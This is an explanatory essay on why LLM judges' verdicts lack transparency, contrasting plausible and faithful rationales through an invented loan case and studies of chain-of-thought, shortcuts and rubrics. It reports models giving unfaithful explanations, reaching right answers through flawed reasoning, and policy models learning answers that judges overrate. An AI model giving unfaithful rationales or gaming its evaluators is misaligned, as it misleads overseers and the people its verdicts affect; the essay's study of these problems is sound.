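# Why prompt-based judgements by large language models lack transparency, and what intrinsic reasoning checks could add

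## What is a prompt-based judgement, and what would make it transparent?

A prompt-based judgement is a decision that a large language model (LLM) returns in response to written instructions. An LLM is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. The prompt describes a case and asks for a decision, and the model's continuation contains that decision, called the verdict, such as a grade for an essay, "true" or "false" for a claim, or a choice between two chatbot replies. The model usually also writes a justification, called the rationale, before or after the verdict.

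An LLM judge is a model prompted to evaluate a text, a claim or a case. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) proposed the method for scoring chatbots, and reported that strong models agreed with human preferences over 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with each other. LLM judges are now also used on text that no model wrote, so *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) recommends that researchers state whether their judge evaluates other models' output or annotates ordinary text. High agreement with people is evidence that the verdicts are sound, but it doesn't show how the model reached them.

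### From prompt to verdict

In an invented example, a lender tells an LLM to reject a loan application if monthly debt payments, including those on the new loan, would exceed 40% of monthly income, and to approve it otherwise. The applicant, Dana Reyes, earns $4,000 a month, already pays $1,400 a month on debts, and wants a car loan that would add $400. Her file also lists her postcode and employer, which the rule ignores. The prompt asks for APPROVE or REJECT and a reason. The model returns REJECT, with the reason that payments would be $1,800 a month, or 45% of income, which is above the limit.

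Prompts used in research are hardly longer. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave models a mortgage applicant's name, credit score range, income, county and loan details, then asked for the letter A to approve or B to deny.

The model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities and picks one token, either the most likely one or one drawn at random according to those probabilities. It adds that token to the text and repeats. A verdict is therefore one or two tokens generated this way. Tripathy and Buckmann blocked every token except A and B, took the higher-scoring letter as the decision, and used the gap between the two scores as a measure of confidence.

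*Auditing the Judge* (2026) does something similar with probabilities. Write q for the total probability that the model puts on the tokens expressing a given verdict. Then, for the loan,

p(REJECT) = q(REJECT) / (q(APPROVE) + q(REJECT)).

If the model puts 0.63 on REJECT, 0.27 on APPROVE and the rest on irrelevant tokens, p(REJECT) is 0.63/0.90, or 0.70. A reader who sees only the word REJECT cannot tell whether the probability was 0.51, 0.70 or 0.99. Reporting a single score also hides the distribution. Suppose a judge grading from 1 to 5 puts 0.40 on a 3, 0.35 on a 4 and 0.25 on a 5. The most likely score is 3, but the weighted average is 3.85. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), the average was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons.

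These numbers are meaningful only if the verdict appears at the token where they are read, and often it doesn't. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, found that three judges from the Qwen3 family did not open with a verdict on 12% to 49% of the answer pairs they compared. On pairs like these, verdicts forced from the first token mostly favoured whichever answer the prompt had shown first. Swapping the order flipped 89.7% of the forced verdicts, compared with 47.5% when the judge could write out its reply. When a judge reasons before deciding, the probability of its verdict can barely vary. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) examined a judge whose required format put a reasoning field before the verdict field, and across 279 replies the probability of the verdict word never fell below 0.99998. *Cherry-pick Override* attributes this to the reasoning, which had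 already committed the model to the verdict that the token then repeated.

### The same job with labelled cases

The lender could instead use a supervised pipeline, a system trained on past cases with correct labels. In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) tried both approaches on the same set of about 396,000 loans from the lending platform LendingClub, each labelled as repaid or defaulted. They trained LightGBM, a program that combines many small decision trees, on 80% of the loans. The LLMs got no training on the task, only a prompt containing 21 facts about the loan and a request for the probability of repayment with a brief explanation.

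LightGBM ranked the loans better than the LLMs did. Its ROC-AUC (the chance that a randomly chosen repaid loan ranks above a randomly chosen defaulted one) was 0.73, against 0.61 to 0.67 for the LLMs. The LLMs had only 7 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), so the gap is weak evidence about today's best models.

The more lasting difference is where the standard of judgement comes from. LightGBM learned its standard from the labels, whereas a prompted model gets it from the instructions and its original training text. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* presents this as an advantage in content moderation, because the developer supplies a policy at the moment of use and can replace it without retraining. The drawback is sensitivity to how the input is presented. In *Accept or Deny?*, Azime, Kanubala and colleagues (2025) gave ten LLMs loan files from Ghana, Germany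 and the United States in six text formats, and found that the format alone changed both accuracy and the gap in treatment between men and women.

The prompted model returns sentences along with its verdict, whereas LightGBM returns only a number. Training a model like LightGBM rewards only a match with the label, which is the source of the complaint that such systems lack traceable logic. Whether the prompted model's sentences fix this depends on how they relate to its verdict.

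### Reasons before and reasons after

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes the two orders in which a system can produce a verdict y and a rationale z for an input x. The system can predict first, drawing y from p(y | x) and then z from p(z | x, y), where the bar means "given". Or the system can explain first, drawing z from p(z | x) and then y from p(y | x, z).

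In the first order, the written rationale cannot have produced the verdict, because the verdict came first. The rationale might still describe the cause correctly, as a person can explain a decision after making it. The second order includes chain-of-thought, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer. For Reyes, it would read: $1,400 plus $400 is $1,800; $1,800 is 45% of $4,000; 45% exceeds 40%; REJECT. This text could shape the verdict. But p(y | x, z) is still conditioned on x, the whole file including the postcode, and nothing in the formula requires the verdict to depend on the written steps.

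People readily assume that it does use them. OpenAI says developers can review the chain-of-thought of its moderation models to understand how the models reach their decisions. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain-of-thought also treated it as a way to interpret the model.

### Correct, plausible, faithful

Most of the confusion in this area comes from conflating three properties: the correctness of a verdict, the plausibility of its rationale, and the faithfulness of that rationale. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, gave the last two their usual definitions. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. They were writing about explanation methods in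 general, and *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) applied the distinction to the explanations LLMs write of their own answers, which it describes as good at seeming logical but not guaranteed to be accurate.

Suppose the model has learned from its training text to associate Reyes's postcode with unpaid debts, and this association determines the verdict. If only the postcode were changed, the verdict would become APPROVE. The rationale about 45% of income is then unfaithful, because the debt ratio did not determine the verdict. This is so even though the rationale is true, relevant and convincing, and the original verdict is correct under the lender's rule.

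Suppose the same model writes "REJECT, because of the applicant's postcode". The rationale is implausible, because no loan officer would accept it as a reason, but it is faithful. An auditor should much prefer it to a plausible rationale that is unfaithful.

Correctness is separate from both. Suppose the model adds $1,400 and $400, gets $1,500, calculates that this is 37.5% of income, and approves the loan. If the wrong sum led to the approval, the rationale is faithful even though the verdict is wrong. In *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the US standards agency NIST, Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) distinguish "decision accuracy" from "explanation accuracy".

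AlMarri and colleagues found a mismatch of this sort in the model Gemma-2-9B. They asked it whether an applicant's debt-to-income ratio helps or hurts the chance of repayment, and its answer was that the effect is negative. They then used SHAP, a method that estimates how far each input moves a model's output, and found that high ratios raised Gemma's repayment estimates. Because the question was about the ratio in general, the mismatch shows that Gemma's answer misdescribed how it tends to use the ratio, but doesn't test its explanation of any particular loan decision. The result is still a reason not to take a model's stated reasons on trust.

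*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, 2025) makes faithfulness measurable by defining it as the difference between the set of factors an explanation implies were influential and the set that actually were. For Reyes, the first set contains the debt ratio and the second contains the postcode. Identifying the factors in the second set takes experiments, such as the postcode swap, rather than human ratings of the rationale. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that anyone who could tell by reading whether an explanation matched the model's workings wouldn't need the explanation, and that ratings of its quality end up measuring plausibility.

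They also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation short enough to read is an approximation that must leave something out, so a determined critic will always find an input on which it fails. It is more useful to ask whether the explanation is faithful enough for this task or for cases like this one.

Researchers define "faithful" differently. Barez and colleagues call a chain-of-thought faithful only if its reasoning is also sound, which would rule out the loan example with the wrong sum. Jacovi and Goldberg's narrower sense is more useful for an audit, because an auditor needs rationales that expose the model's mistakes.

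### What a reader could do with a transparent judgement

By the strictest standard in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016), a model is transparent if a person can take its input and parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the output. The lender's 40% rule easily meets this standard. An LLM with billions of parameters cannot, and Lipton notes that a deep enough decision tree also fails.

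A more modest standard is based on what a reader can do with the judgement. The reader should be able to trace the rejection of Reyes to its grounds, the 45% figure and the two debts behind it. The reader should also be able to predict the verdict on a similar case. At an income of $5,000, the same payments come to 36%, so the model ought to approve. If a verdict is wrong, the reader should be able to find the faulty step, such as the $1,500 sum, and know that correcting it would change the outcome.

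All of this depends on the rationale being faithful. If the postcode is driving the verdict, a reader who relies on the 45% rationale will attribute the rejection to the wrong grounds and wrongly expect an approval at $5,000. Checking the arithmetic won't reveal the problem, because the arithmetic is correct. A plausible but unfaithful rationale can leave the reader worse off than no rationale. Jacovi and Goldberg think this combination may be the worst case when a court relies on a model's prediction of reoffending.

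### Intrinsic reasoning checks

A lender that turns Reyes down never learns whether she would have repaid. Many judgements are like this, with no right answer available to check them against. Intrinsic reasoning checks are appealing in these cases because they use only the model's own answers, written steps or internal states, and require no outside reference answer at the time of use.

One kind of check compares the model's answers with each other. The lender runs the file ten times, or runs it again with a new postcode, and sees whether the verdict stays the same. Another kind tests the written steps, including whether $1,400 and $400 make $1,800 and whether REJECT follows from 45%. The third kind reads the model's internal states, or activations, which are the numbers it computes between input and output. This typically relies on a probe, a small classifier trained to read some property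 from those numbers, such as whether an answer is wrong. Training a probe usually requires cases with known answers, but it still fits the definition because the trained probe doesn't need a known answer to check a new loan.

Researchers use the word "intrinsic" in different ways. In work on interpretability, it describes models simple enough to understand directly, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) contrasts this intrinsic interpretability with explanations added afterwards. No LLM is intrinsically interpretable in that sense. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses "intrinsic self-correction" for a model revising its answer without external feedback, and *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) specifies that this excludes tools, human comments and known correct labels. *Logical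 Consistency as a Bridge* (Mi, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) uses "intrinsic" more narrowly. Its "intrinsic patterns" are signals from the process of generating an answer, such as activations, confidence and agreement between repeated answers, and it contrasts these with the verdict a model gives when asked to judge its own answer. If the lender shows the model its rejection of Reyes and asks whether it was right, the reply is intrinsic by Huang and colleagues' definition, because the model receives no external feedback, but not by Mi and colleagues'.

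## Why are supervised pipelines said to give verdicts without traceable logic?

The complaint is about how supervised pipelines learn, so it applies even to one whose verdicts are nearly always correct. It can be set out in four premises:

1. Training adjusts a model to reduce its errors on labelled examples.
2. Many different internal routes from input to output give the same labels.
3. Training therefore does not select the route that a person would accept.
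4. The finished model returns a label or a score, with no steps attached.

If all four hold, someone who receives a verdict cannot tell what produced it, or whether they would accept it as a reason.

The first premise is close to a definition. Supervised training searches for the parameters θ that minimise the average penalty

(1/N) Σ ℓ(f_θ(x_i), y_i),

where x_i is one of N past cases, y_i is its label, f_θ(x_i) is the model's output, and the penalty ℓ grows as the output departs from the label. The reasons behind a label appear nowhere in the formula. Developers often add a penalty for complexity, but the simplest route isn't always an acceptable one.

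### Two rules with the same score

Suppose a lender has 1,000 past loans, each labelled as repaid or defaulted. One rule predicts default when debt payments exceed 40% of income. Another predicts default for applicants from certain postcodes. Each rule is right about 900 loans, and their errors overlap like this:

| | Postcode rule right | Postcode rule wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Debt rule right | 820 | 80 |
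| Debt rule wrong | 80 | 20 |

A model that learned the debt rule and a model that learned the postcode rule would both score 90%. They would also tie on the 160 loans where the rules disagree, because the labels match each rule on 80 of them. Any two rules with equal overall scores will tie on the cases where they disagree. Even a model that followed the rules where they agree and chose at random where they don't would score about 90%.

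If the lender expands to a city where postcode is unrelated to repayment, the debt rule might still be right for 90% of new applicants, while the postcode rule would do no better than chance. Dana Reyes, whose payments would come to 45% of her income, fails the debt rule wherever she lives, but the postcode rule could approve her if she moved across the street.

*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) calls it "predictive multiplicity" when almost equally good models make conflicting predictions, and warns that their explanations may contradict each other too. The usual testing on held-out cases doesn't solve the problem if those cases come from the same source as the training data. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) connects predictive multiplicity to "underspecification", where a training process can produce many models that look identical on such tests but behave differently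 in use.

### Shortcuts

A model that relies on the postcode has learned a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines the idea by splitting the input into a core feature and a spurious one. The spurious feature carries information about the answer that the core feature lacks during training, but none in use. The postcode fits this definition if the lender moves to the new city. Among the past loans, the debt rule was right 98% of the time when the postcode rule agreed with it (820 of 840) and 50% when it didn't. Because the postcode was informative about those loans, training on them could lead a model to use it.

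*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) looked for shortcuts in two text classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, trained on the same labels. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. An LLM proposed surface patterns, such as a negation word in the second sentence, and statistical tests narrowed these to ten that tended to accompany a particular label. An LLM then edited the sentences to remove a pattern while preserving the relationship between them, and the study measured whether the classifier's probability for the associated label fell. BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on six. One pattern multiplied the odds of a "contradiction" label by ten in the data, yet neither classifier relied on it. So inspecting the training data isn't enough to tell which patterns a classifier relies on.

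High average accuracy can hide the damage that shortcuts do. An ordinary BERT classifier for toxic comments was right 92.6% of the time overall, but only 59.0% of the time on its worst group when comments were grouped by toxicity and the demographic identity they mentioned. Shortcuts aren't inevitable, though. Ravuru and Srivastava found none when they applied the same procedure to classifiers of positive and negative reviews. They had expected this because the words that correlate with a review's label are what the task measures.

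Training can also favour the shortcut. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved this for a small two-layer network. In their data, the correct label depends on whether two inputs are the same, but a third input matches the label in all but a small fraction of cases. The network learns to use the third input first, and does so exponentially fast. If the exceptions are rare enough, its accuracy approaches 100% where the shortcut works and 0% where it fails, even with about as much data as it would need to learn the correct rule without the shortcut. They also have preliminary evidence that, with more exceptions, the network eventually learns both the shortcut and the correct rule. The loan example has a similar structure, since the debt rule compares two numbers while the postcode rule uses one field. But the proof covers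 a single artificial dataset, and doesn't show how often this happens in practice.

### Right answers from faulty steps

The same gap exists for models that write out their steps. Many of them learn by outcome supervision, which rewards only the final answer, so the answer serves as the label. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) found that outcome supervision was enough to keep wrong answers low, but that feedback on the steps helped reduce errors in the steps themselves.

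In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured how often language models reach right answers through unsound reasoning. They generated solutions to 204 competition mathematics problems with DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models trained with outcome rewards. Of these problems, 146 asked for an answer and the rest for a proof. Mathematics graduate students with competition experience judged whether the reasoning was sound, with three rounds of review by different annotators. The models answered 117 of the 146 answer problems correctly (80.1%), but only 58 solutions (39.7%) also had sound reasoning, so about half of the right answers rested on flawed work. On the 31 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the models got 13 answers right, none of them by sound reasoning. The main error was a logical fallacy in 59.8% of the flawed solutions and guessing in 34.1%,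 typically by noticing a pattern in a few examples without proving it.

The standard was strict, since every step had to follow from the problem and the earlier steps, and a true claim without justification could be enough to fail a solution. Guo and colleagues also had no comparison model trained without outcome rewards. Their result shows that these models can give correct answers without sound reasoning, but not that the rewards cause this.

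Newer models look much better under a more lenient standard. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, collected 237 solutions to hard physics questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and counted a step as an error only if it was false, not if it merely lacked a proof. Of the 154 solutions with right answers, 24 contained a false step. In 22 of those, the error didn't affect the answer, for example because the model later repaired it or because it concerned a side issue. The other two answers rested on a bad argument. One of the two questions asked whether a mute raises or lowers a resonance frequency of a violin. The model answered "down" because the amplitude decreases, which is the wrong quantity, but the mute's added mass also lowers the frequency. The difference from Guo and colleagues' results could come from the models, the subject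 or the standard, and the two studies can't separate these.

*GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) is a closer comparison for judgements about texts. It checked each step of a model's reasoning against the passages it was supposed to rely on. Of the reasoning traces with at least one unsupported step, 49.5% still reached the right answer. The test set deliberately consisted of traces that LLM judges had disagreed about, so the figure applies to hard cases.

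There is a good argument that outcome supervision nevertheless improves reasoning. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, assume that sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than unsound reasoning. Suppose half of a model's attempts are sound, and that sound attempts succeed 90% of the time and unsound ones 40%. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is 0.65. The training method they analyse reinforces an attempt according to how far its reward exceeds the average for its group of attempts. Sound attempts average 0.25 above it and unsound attempts 0.25 below, so training makes sound reasoning more common.

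This works only because of the gap between 90% and 40%. In the loan example, the debt rule and the postcode rule are both right 90% of the time, so the reward does not favour either. This problem is probably worse in judgement tasks than in mathematics, because a bad reason will often lead to the right verdict when only two are possible.

### Does a written rationale escape the argument?

An LLM judge that has been asked for reasons returns steps, so the fourth premise no longer applies to it, but the other three still do. An LLM's original training also consists of matching labels, where the label at each position is the next token of an existing text. Many internal routes could lead to the sentence "payments would be 45% of income", and training rewards the sentence whichever route produced it. The rationale is more output from the same kind of network that produced the verdict, and nothing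 in the prompt forces the model to report the route it used. The model can satisfy a request for its real reasons with any text that reads like reasons.

This shows only that a rationale could be disconnected from the verdict. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested whether answers depend on the written reasoning. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, with outcome rewards on 40 reasoning tasks, then cut its reasoning off at successive points and measured how much this changed the probability of its final answer. On 19 of the 40 tasks, the answer depended less on the written reasoning after training than before. On 18, the dependence was close to zero by the end of training, which means the answer was in effect fixed before the model wrote any reasoning.

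On tasks where training raised accuracy by more than 50 points, the model's answers reliably came to depend more on its reasoning. On tasks where this dependence ended up low, training the model to answer directly, without reasoning, worked about as well. Yu and colleagues conclude that the model didn't need written reasoning for those tasks. If the same is true of LLM judges, their rationales are least likely to matter on easy cases, such as an application that a model can reject without written reasoning.

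### Where the argument overreaches

A supervised pipeline can have traceable logic even if it prints no trace with its verdict. LightGBM, the loan model in AlMarri and colleagues' comparison, is made up of many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no tests on the applicant's data. Anyone with the model can print every test that led to a verdict, but the list is too long for a person to follow.

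Some supervised models have traces short enough to read. A decision tree could learn from the same 1,000 labelled loans to test only whether debt payments exceed 40% of income, and a clerk could apply that test by hand. Opacity therefore comes from a model's size and form, not from supervised training itself. A readable model may still learn to use postcode instead of debt, since the labels don't favour debt over postcode, but a reader would see postcode in the rule. Detecting that reliance in an unreadable model takes an experiment like Ravuru and Srivastava's. Probes can also learn shortcuts, because they too are trained on labels.

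*FakeSpotter* (2026), a tool for detecting misinformation, tries to combine a readable decision with an LLM's grasp of language. The LLM scores a text on a short list of named features, following a written rubric for each. A logistic regression then makes the decision by adding up the scores with fixed weights and converting the sum into a probability. A reader can see how much each feature contributed to the decision, but every score is a prompt-based judgement, so the scoring is still hard to trace.

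### Extracting the decisive passages

When a classifier is too large to interpret directly, researchers often try to identify which parts of the input determined its verdict. The basic method, as Sun describes it, gives every token an importance score. One way to compute the score is to delete the token and measure how much the output changes. Another, called LIME, fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour around one input and takes the scores from that model. Scores for single tokens miss combinations, such as a name in a claim that matters only because the same name appears in the evidence.

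Two tests check whether the extracted passages matter to the classifier's verdict. Suppose the classifier gives "violation" a probability of 0.90 based on the full text of a court case. If the probability is still 0.85 based on the passages alone, they are nearly sufficient. If it drops to 0.30 when the passages are removed from the full text, they are also fairly comprehensive, meaning that they contain most of what the verdict depended on.

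In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) ran these tests on two extraction methods and then showed the results to a lawyer. They trained a LEGAL-BERT classifier to predict from the text of a case whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation. It reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances false alarms against misses) of 0.77. The extraction method MaRC scored 0.61 for sufficiency and 0.78 for comprehensiveness (higher is better), and the other method, ISR, scored 0.28 and 0.62. Random selection scored 0.25 and 0.45.

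One legal expert then marked the important passages in ten cases. A second expert, who saw only the passages from all three sources, judged whether they supported a finding of violation and whether they were enough to establish one. ISR's passages met neither criterion in nine of the ten cases, and MaRC's met neither in seven. Many were fragments such as "stated that, based" or strings of numbers such as "26/77, 28/77, 43/77", whereas the first expert had chosen whole paragraphs that kept the order of events.

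One expert judged ten cases, so the exact counts mean little, but any lawyer would find fragments like these hard to use. The extractions may be faithful but implausible because the classifier relies on scraps of text that no lawyer would accept as grounds. MaRC's high scores suggest this. Or the extractions may misrepresent the classifier. When Namazov and colleagues used a different test, which removes the highlighted tokens and retrains the classifier without them, ISR did better than MaRC, and neither was the best method. Even a perfect extraction would show only which words mattered, so a reader would still have to guess how the classifier got from those words to "violation".

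## How are prompts used to make a model show its reasoning?

The simplest way to get a reason from a model is to ask for one after the verdict. For Dana Reyes, the prompt could be this, followed by her loan file:

> Can this applicant afford the loan? Answer APPROVE or REJECT, then explain your answer in one sentence.

A chain-of-thought prompt reverses the order:

> Can this applicant afford the loan? Work through the figures step by step, then finish with APPROVE or REJECT.

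*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced this method. The prompt included worked examples with their intermediate steps written out, and the model produced similar steps for new problems. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) found that adding "Let's think step by step" was often enough without the examples.

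Neither prompt tells the model what to look for. A more structured prompt names the criteria and asks for a score on each:

> Rate this application from 1 to 5 on how affordable the payments are and how secure the applicant's job is. Write one sentence of evidence before each score. Then answer APPROVE or REJECT.

*G-Eval* (2023) was an early version of this for grading text written by models. Its prompt contained a definition of one criterion, such as coherence, evaluation steps that the model had written from that definition, and an instruction to give a score. Separate scores show where the model rated an application low, but they don't determine the verdict. If Reyes gets a 2 for affordability and a 4 for job security, the prompt above still allows the model to approve or reject her.

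A written policy removes that freedom:

> Add the new loan's monthly payment to the applicant's existing debt payments and divide by monthly income. If the result is above 40%, answer REJECT. Otherwise answer APPROVE. Ignore everything else in the file. Show each calculation before you answer.

A reader can check the reply against this policy line by line. That is harder in content moderation, where a policy may depend on words like "harmful". Even with this policy, the instruction to "ignore everything else" doesn't guarantee that the model will ignore Reyes's postcode, which it still receives. To be sure the postcode has no effect, the lender must delete it from the file.

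Reasoning models need no request for steps, because their developers have trained them to write a long chain-of-thought before answering:

> Can this applicant afford the loan? Answer APPROVE or REJECT.

Reasoning models don't always write a reasoning trace, though. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* that the small model Qwen3-1.7B often skipped its reasoning even with its reasoning mode on. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models may do no reasoning on prompts they treat as easy, according to *Reasoning*, a guide to the UK AI Security Institute's testing software. An obvious rejection could therefore come with no trace to inspect.

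### Why the order matters

Suppose the model gives REJECT a probability of 0.70 and APPROVE 0.30, and picks between them at random in those proportions. If the verdict comes first, about three runs in ten will open with APPROVE, and the model will continue from whichever word it picked. After REJECT it might write that 45% of income is too much to spend on debt, and after APPROVE that Reyes's steady job makes 45% manageable. Neither sentence can have caused the verdict, because each was written after it, and a reader who sees only one won't know that the other was possible.

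Reasoning can affect the verdict if it comes first. A model does a limited amount of computation for each token, so if it gives the verdict first, it has to get from the file to REJECT without writing out any intermediate steps. If it works step by step, it can write down "$1,800" and use that figure to calculate the percentage. But the model doesn't have to use what it wrote, so some systems do more than put the reasoning first. They make the judge commit to its evidence before it scores, or they use ordinary code to compute the verdict from the stated reasons.

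### Does reasoning make judges more accurate?

The cleanest way to find out is to use a model whose reasoning can be switched on and off, and keep the prompt the same. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, did this with three small Qwen 3 models, of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The judges had to pick the better of two answers to questions from RewardBench, a standard test for this task, and they saw every pair in both orders. With reasoning off, Jayarao and colleagues also tried adding seven worked examples or a rubric (a list of criteria) to the prompt. The largest model was right this often, in percent:

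| | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning off | 95.1 | 60.1 | 84.2 | 77.1 |
| Off, with seven examples | 94.3 | 69.4 | 91.7 | 79.2 |
| Off, with a rubric | 93.2 | 68.9 | 95.3 | 78.5 |
| Reasoning on | 96.1 | 78.8 | 87.7 | 96.1 |

On average over the four categories, reasoning added 10.5 points and took 1.8 times as much computation. The seven examples added 4.5 points and took about eight times as much, because the model had to process them again with every pair. Reasoning also made the judge less sensitive to the order of the answers, raising the share of pairs on which it gave the same verdict in both orders from 83.4% to 91.3%.

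The Chat Hard results are also evidence that the written reasoning can affect the verdict. Switching reasoning on changed the outcome for about a quarter of these pairs, which differ in subtle ways. The judge was right only with reasoning on for 22.5% of them, and only with it off for 4.0%. Some of these changes are chance, since the models pick tokens at random in both modes, but chance alone would produce about as many losses as gains. On the ordinary Chat pairs, the two modes disagreed less than 5% of the time, which fits Yu and colleagues' finding that written reasoning matters least on tasks the model can do without it. The results don't show that the reasons in the text decided the hard cases, because writing at length also gives the model more computation.

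Safety is the exception in the table. The rubric beat reasoning by 95.3% to 87.7% with the largest model and by 84.5% to 71.7% with the middle one. With the smallest model, the rubric scored 44.0% and reasoning 48.1%, both worse than chance, although Jayarao and colleagues describe the rubric's advantage as holding across model sizes. The safety rubrics spelled out what a correct refusal contains and penalised hedging, amplifying harmful content, and refusing harmless requests. Jayarao and colleagues think the rubrics worked because safety verdicts depend on a policy. That seems right to me about judging in general. The loan case also depends on a policy, since reasoning about Reyes's finances wouldn't reveal that this lender's limit is 40% and not 50%. The comparison doesn't show how well a rubric and reasoning would work together, because only judges with reasoning off received the rubric.

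Liu and colleagues also found that judges scored higher with reasoning. Qwen3-8B picked the better of two answers 79.8% of the time without reasoning and 85.0% with it. After training on the task, the figures were 90.0% and 94.8%. However, the "correct" labels came from a larger reasoning model, gpt-oss-120b, so a judge that made the same mistakes as that model was marked right. The trained reasoning judge had an extra advantage because it had learned from gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning as well as its labels.

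More reasoning helped too, but with diminishing returns. Liu and colleagues trained three versions of Qwen3-8B to score single answers from 0 to 9, each on gpt-oss-120b reasoning of a different length. The versions wrote an average of 43, 200 and 982 tokens before scoring. Their agreement with gpt-oss-120b was 79.9, 86.0 and 89.3 respectively, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

They also tested rubrics that gpt-oss-120b wrote for each question. With an untrained judge, Qwen3-14B with reasoning off, the rubrics raised agreement from 41.7 to 60.9. After the judge was trained on gpt-oss-120b's scores, they raised agreement only from 87.8 to 89.7. Rubrics are probably most useful when the judge hasn't already learned the standard. High agreement didn't make the judges robust. Models trained to score well with the reasoning judges learned to write answers that those judges overrated.

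In *JudgeLRM*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B to reason before scoring two answers. They used outcome supervision, rewarding the model for following the format and for scores that matched the training labels, but not for sound reasoning. On about 1,000 human-labelled comparisons, it reached an F1 score of 75.1 out of 100, compared with 72.5 for DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. The same Qwen model reached 68.0 when they trained it by imitation to give scores without reasoning. Because the two Qwen versions also differ in training method, reasoning may not account for the whole seven-point gap.

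The gap tended to be larger for question types that more often required reasoning to judge, although there were only five types. Longer reasoning wasn't better in itself. When Chen and colleagues added a small reward for writing more than 120 tokens of reasoning, F1 fell to 71.3. The longer reasoning in Liu and colleagues' experiment came from a stronger model, which might explain why it helped there.

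### Small changes in wording

The effect of a prompt also depends on its wording. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) prompted reasoning models to check solutions to mathematics problems step by step. In some cases, changing a few words of the instruction moved the F1 score by up to 3 to 4 points. This is more than the 2.6-point gap between JudgeLRM and DeepSeek-R1, so small differences between judges may partly reflect how well each prompt suited the model.

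A change in F1 can also understate how many verdicts changed. Suppose a new prompt wording corrects ten wrong verdicts out of 100 and makes seven correct ones wrong. Accuracy rises by only 3 percentage points, but 17 applicants get a different decision. None of them could tell from the rationale that their decision depended on the wording, because a sentence about 45% of income reads the same either way.

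Khalifa and colleagues found that models asked to check a solution sometimes gave no usable verdict, either because they tried to solve the problem themselves and then answered in the wrong format, or because they repeated themselves until they ran out of tokens. For one 14-billion-parameter model, accurate checks usually took fewer than 3,000 tokens, while many inaccurate ones ran to 7,000 or 8,000. Structured prompts can also cause problems for small models. When given a rubric, Jayarao and colleagues' smallest judge failed to give its verdict in the required form on 16% of the pairs in the Reasoning category, compared with 3% for their largest judge.

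### What commercial models show

Anyone who runs a downloadable model on their own computer can read every token it writes, including the whole chain-of-thought. Most of the big commercial services don't allow this. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a developer guide that covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, no setting returns the raw chain-of-thought. Developers can get a summary written by a different model, but on newer models they have to request it. OpenAI also withholds the raw reasoning of its models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, and provides a summary only on request. Google returns only summaries for its Gemini 2.5 and 3 models. According to SpaceXSI's *Reasoning*, Grok 4.7 provides summaries, and the reasoning itself is available only in encrypted form.

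DeepSeek is an exception. Its *Thinking Mode*, which covers the V4 models, describes a service that returns the chain-of-thought in a separate field from the answer.

The chain-of-thought may leave out something that influenced the model, and a summary of it may leave out more. If one line of a long trace reads "this postcode has a lot of defaults" and the summary drops it, the lender sees only the debt ratio. Anthropic says that its summaries preserve the key ideas, but customers can't check this because they don't have the original. If a step is missing or wrong, they can't tell whether the judge or the summarising model made the mistake. Google nevertheless advises developers to study the summaries to see how Gemini reached a conclusion.

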